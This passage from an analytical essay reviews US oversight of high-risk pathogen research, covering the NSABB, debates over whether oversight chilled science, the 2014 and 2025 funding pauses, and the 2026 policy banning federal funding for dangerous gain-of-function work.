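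Carrie Wolinetz used to run the NIH office that administers the board. In her testimony to a Senate committee, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, Wolinetz (2024) called the US framework "arguably" the most rigorous in the world for pathogen research, and said its policies took years to develop and drew on several agencies, outside reports and public comment. She may well be right, but her comparison covers the whole framework, including the select agent program, which NIH does not run. A country could have the world's strictest rules and still give its main research funder too much control over the advisory board.

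Other countries may have weaker oversight than the United States. Smith and Kamradt-Scott thought the board was open to accusations of conflicts of interest, yet they advised Australia to set up a similar one. Australia's main medical research funder was planning to leave the review of dual-use work to researchers and their institutions.

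## The charge that oversight chilled legitimate research, and the policy of 2026

Many scientists make the opposite complaint, that the board and the rules it inspired discouraged useful research, or would have if the government had taken all of the board's advice. They first objected to the board's 2011 attempt to keep the methods of two bird flu papers out of print.

### What a published method leaves out

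The board feared that someone hostile might use the methods to repeat the work. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) thought published methods alone would not be enough to do this. A paper's methods section is a brief overview rather than a step-by-step protocol, and it usually leaves out the failures. Laboratories also depend on manual skills that their staff cannot fully describe.

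Their best example comes from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where scientists created a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010. The published paper spent only two sentences on the difficulty of transplanting the genome. In interviews, the scientists described two years of failures, during which the specialist responsible considered giving up. She got 2,000 successful transplants when a colleague working beside her with the same reagents got 20, apparently because she was gentler with the pipette.

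Turning a laboratory result into a weapon is harder still. Soviet scientists took 20 years to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague and about five to scale up their anthrax and smallpox weapons.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also faulted the board's investigation. The board had interviewed the lead authors and flu experts, but not the scientists and technicians who did the laboratory work, and important details about the difficulty of the experiments came out only after it had given its advice. The two critics wanted the board to interview those laboratory workers in person and to include a reviewer with hands-on experience of the organism.

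Their argument is a good reason not to treat a paper as a recipe, but a weaker reason to relax oversight of the experiments themselves. The less skilled researcher at the Venter Institute still succeeded 20 times, and a virus that spreads by itself might not need the large-scale production that slowed the Soviet program. The need for unwritten skill also doesn't protect anyone from accidents, because the laboratories doing the work already have it.

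### What the board proposed in 2023

By 2023 the dispute was more about experiments than papers. In *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023), including the former board member Michael Imperiale, wrote that publication was too late to prevent misuse, partly because an author can take a rejected paper to another journal. They were much more worried about the board's latest advice on which experiments needed review.

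The board had made 13 recommendations. These would have widened review the most:

| Matter | Rules at the time | The board's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use research | Seven kinds of experiment on fifteen listed agents and toxins | The same kinds of experiment on any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or agent |
| Review by a federal department | Work expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Work expected to make any pathogen at least moderately transmissible or virulent, if the result would probably pose a severe threat |
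| Vaccine and surveillance work | Exempt from the 2017 review framework | No blanket exemption, but a fast review for urgent work |
| Work without federal money | Mostly outside the rules | The same oversight as federally funded work |

Lowen and colleagues doubted that anyone could apply the new test consistently. The test depended on what a scientist could "reasonably anticipate", but researchers do not fully understand what makes even the best-studied pathogens spread or cause severe disease, and results in laboratory animals may not carry over to people. An institution can easily check whether an organism is on a list of fifteen, but Lowen and colleagues expected that, without a list, institutions would reach different answers and delay routine work.

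They feared that scientists would now need federal review for ordinary practices, such as passing pathogens through animals to maintain virulence that the pathogens would otherwise lose in the laboratory. They also asked whether vaccine development could have moved so fast in the first year of COVID-19 under the proposed rules, and warned that poorer institutions might give up microbiology. They thought local biosafety committees should do most of the reviewing, with federal involvement in proportion to the risk.

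The fear about routine animal work was probably exaggerated, since few such experiments would pose a severe threat to public health or national security. But Lipsitch, Relman and their colleagues disliked the severe threat condition, which was a late addition, so the board could hardly have satisfied both groups on this point.

Both groups agreed that the same oversight should apply whoever paid for the research. Lowen and colleagues accepted this without reservation. They also supported merging the two sets of rules and dropping the word "directly" from the definition of dual use research of concern. They objected to the proposal's breadth and vagueness, and to the central role it gave federal reviewers, rather than to oversight itself.

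The government took only part of the board's advice. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the 2024 policy would send more experiments to special review, but was narrower than the 2023 proposal. The government kept the dual use rules to a limited list of pathogens, an approach that Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, attributes to the federal rules before 2026. It also dropped the equal oversight of private research that both groups of critics wanted.

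### Evidence of a chill

The evidence that oversight has discouraged research is mostly testimony and prediction. Lowen and colleagues predicted what would happen if the government adopted the board's advice, but did not count the projects that scientists had already delayed or abandoned. ASM (2026), the professional society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, also gave no figures when it warned that the 2026 policy would hinder work on infectious diseases.

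When Ron Fouchier published a follow-up to his bird flu experiments in 2014, he stated in the acknowledgments that NIH had not funded the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye took this as a sign that scientists might avoid American money for fear that the government would block publication. They may be right, but Fouchier gave no reason in the statement, and few scientists have been through a dispute like his.

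The official figures suggest that the 2017 framework directly affected very little research, since HHS reviewed only four projects. GAO reported that, for two of them, the reviewers found no safer way to answer the scientific question and suggested changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that they had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks.

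These figures do not include experiments that scientists decided not to propose, so they cannot rule out a chilling effect. But critics of weak oversight cite the same four projects as proof that the framework caught almost nothing. If the framework also suppressed much research, many scientists must have changed or dropped their plans before formal review. Some probably did, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

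The 2024 policy had almost no time to discourage anyone through its operation, because President Trump ordered it revised or replaced in the month it was due to take effect.

### The two funding pauses

The clearest interruptions to research came from government orders. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Ebright's figure of 18 affected projects suggests that the pause interrupted some research, but not much.

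The government, not the board, imposed the pause at the start of its policy review. Funding could resume only after HHS adopted its 2017 framework, so researchers whose projects stayed on hold throughout waited about 38 months. Half of that time came after the board had finished its report.

The 2025 suspensions had even less to do with the board, which had stopped meeting by then. Trump's May order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. On 18 June, NIH told institutions how it would terminate or suspend the work. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) summarizes the NIH notice, which concerned research that enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or spread. In 2023 the board had recommended more review before funding, not a general halt.

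### The value of the research

A delay matters more if the research is useful, and experts disagree about how useful it has been. GAO reviewed publications on gain-of-function research of concern and interviewed eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced scientific knowledge, although one of the seven thought the advances were only incremental. According to the publications, the bird flu papers identified mutations that might let the virus spread through the air between mammals. The publications also cited a 2015 experiment with a chimeric coronavirus, built from parts of different viruses, which helped show that some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells.

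The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One who thought it had helped said that scientists used it to generate the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture and test a vaccine. One who disagreed replied that companies and laboratories develop medicines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous strain made in a laboratory will ever appear outside it.

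GAO chose its experts to represent a range of views, so their even split does not show that scientists as a whole are equally divided. GAO also used a broad definition, covering any new or altered trait in a microbe that could increase the risk of human illness or death. The 2017 framework covered only a small part of this category. Evidence that research in the broad category has been useful is therefore a better argument against a broad ban than against strict rules for a few experiments.

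Lipsitch responds to fears of a chill by arguing that clear, narrow rules can leave most research alone. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. Lowen and colleagues had also asked for precise definitions, and a microbiologist who can tell that an experiment falls outside the rules has little reason to abandon it.

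### The 2026 policy

The new policy is broad. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. They closely match the seven effects in the older dual use policies, which required such research to be reviewed rather than banning it.

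The agent can be almost any microbe or biological toxin capable of harming people, animals, plants, food or the environment. The consequences can be less severe than a pandemic, such as a rise in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an agricultural commodity. Microbiologists had objected when the board proposed to review work on any pathogen that met its criteria. The government has now adopted a similarly wide scope and attached a funding ban to it.

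Research that might lead to one of the seven outcomes, but does not clearly fall under the ban, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency can still fund it after the following steps:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the proposal might be covered, and the institution certifies the application.
2. If it might be, the scientist and a local review committee of at least five people carry out an initial analysis of the risks and benefits.
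3. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A new independent third-party review body makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

Officials can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, in a public health emergency or for work critical to national security. The policy also bans federal funding for life science research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and people of concern. It requires checks on laboratory oversight in other countries.

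A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose existing grants immediately and be ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. The same can happen to a scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. Each award must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who knowingly make false claims for its money.

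### How far the policy answers either group

For critics of weak oversight, the new review body is a clear improvement on the 2017 framework in some respects. It serves every federal funding agency, whereas only HHS set up a review under the earlier guidance. It has to publish an annual report and the names of its members, who must have no conflicts of interest. It can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their research is not covered. The audits partly address Parker's concern about projects that scientists do not flag.

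But the funding agencies set up the body, and its members can include government officials. It still only makes recommendations, which the policy does not oblige agencies to accept. It differs from the NSABB mainly in that it reviews every proposal in a defined category before funding, instead of giving general advice when asked. The policy does not create the regulator that Ebright and others wanted, one outside the funding agencies with the power to refuse proposals.

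The policy also does not close the gap in oversight of private research. Institutions that receive federal life science money must report to their main federal funder every year on relevant work paid for by others. This should give the government more information about such work at universities, but does not stop the work. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls, although ignoring this advice may affect their chances of federal funding later. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States, and has assigned an interagency group to explore the options.

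Purely computational research, including the development of models and software to design new biological agents, is exempt from the funding ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the resulting agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI and biology. The exemption is close to the board's position in 2023, when it advised against reviewing computational work for the time being and Lowen and colleagues agreed. The government later asked the board to look again at AI models, but the new policy does not mention the board or give it any role.

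The policy also gives scientists good reason to worry about vague rules. ASM called the line between "dangerous" and "potential" dangerous research ambiguous, and the text supports the complaint. One passage lets agencies fund "potential" research under a risk mitigation plan, but the policy's definition of such a plan rules out using it to allow that research. A scientist who misjudges the line could lose five years of funding, so avoiding the subject may be safest.

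Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invested in safe facilities and training than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

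Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford, had cautiously supported the May 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He told Reardon that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials implement it. So a leading advocate of tighter control now shares some of the microbiologists' concern about unclear rules.

NIH has also drafted a biosafety policy that is closer to what Lowen and colleagues wanted. The draft, published in August as *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biohazards, strengthen local biosafety committees and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. But it would replace NIH's existing guidelines on genetic engineering, not the funding ban.

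The agencies were supposed to issue guidance by 17 November 2026, although another passage in the policy allows them until January 2027. The review body was due by 18 October. It is unclear whether either now exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that research the agency has identified as potentially dangerous stays on hold until both do. Projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 may therefore have been waiting for more than 17 months.
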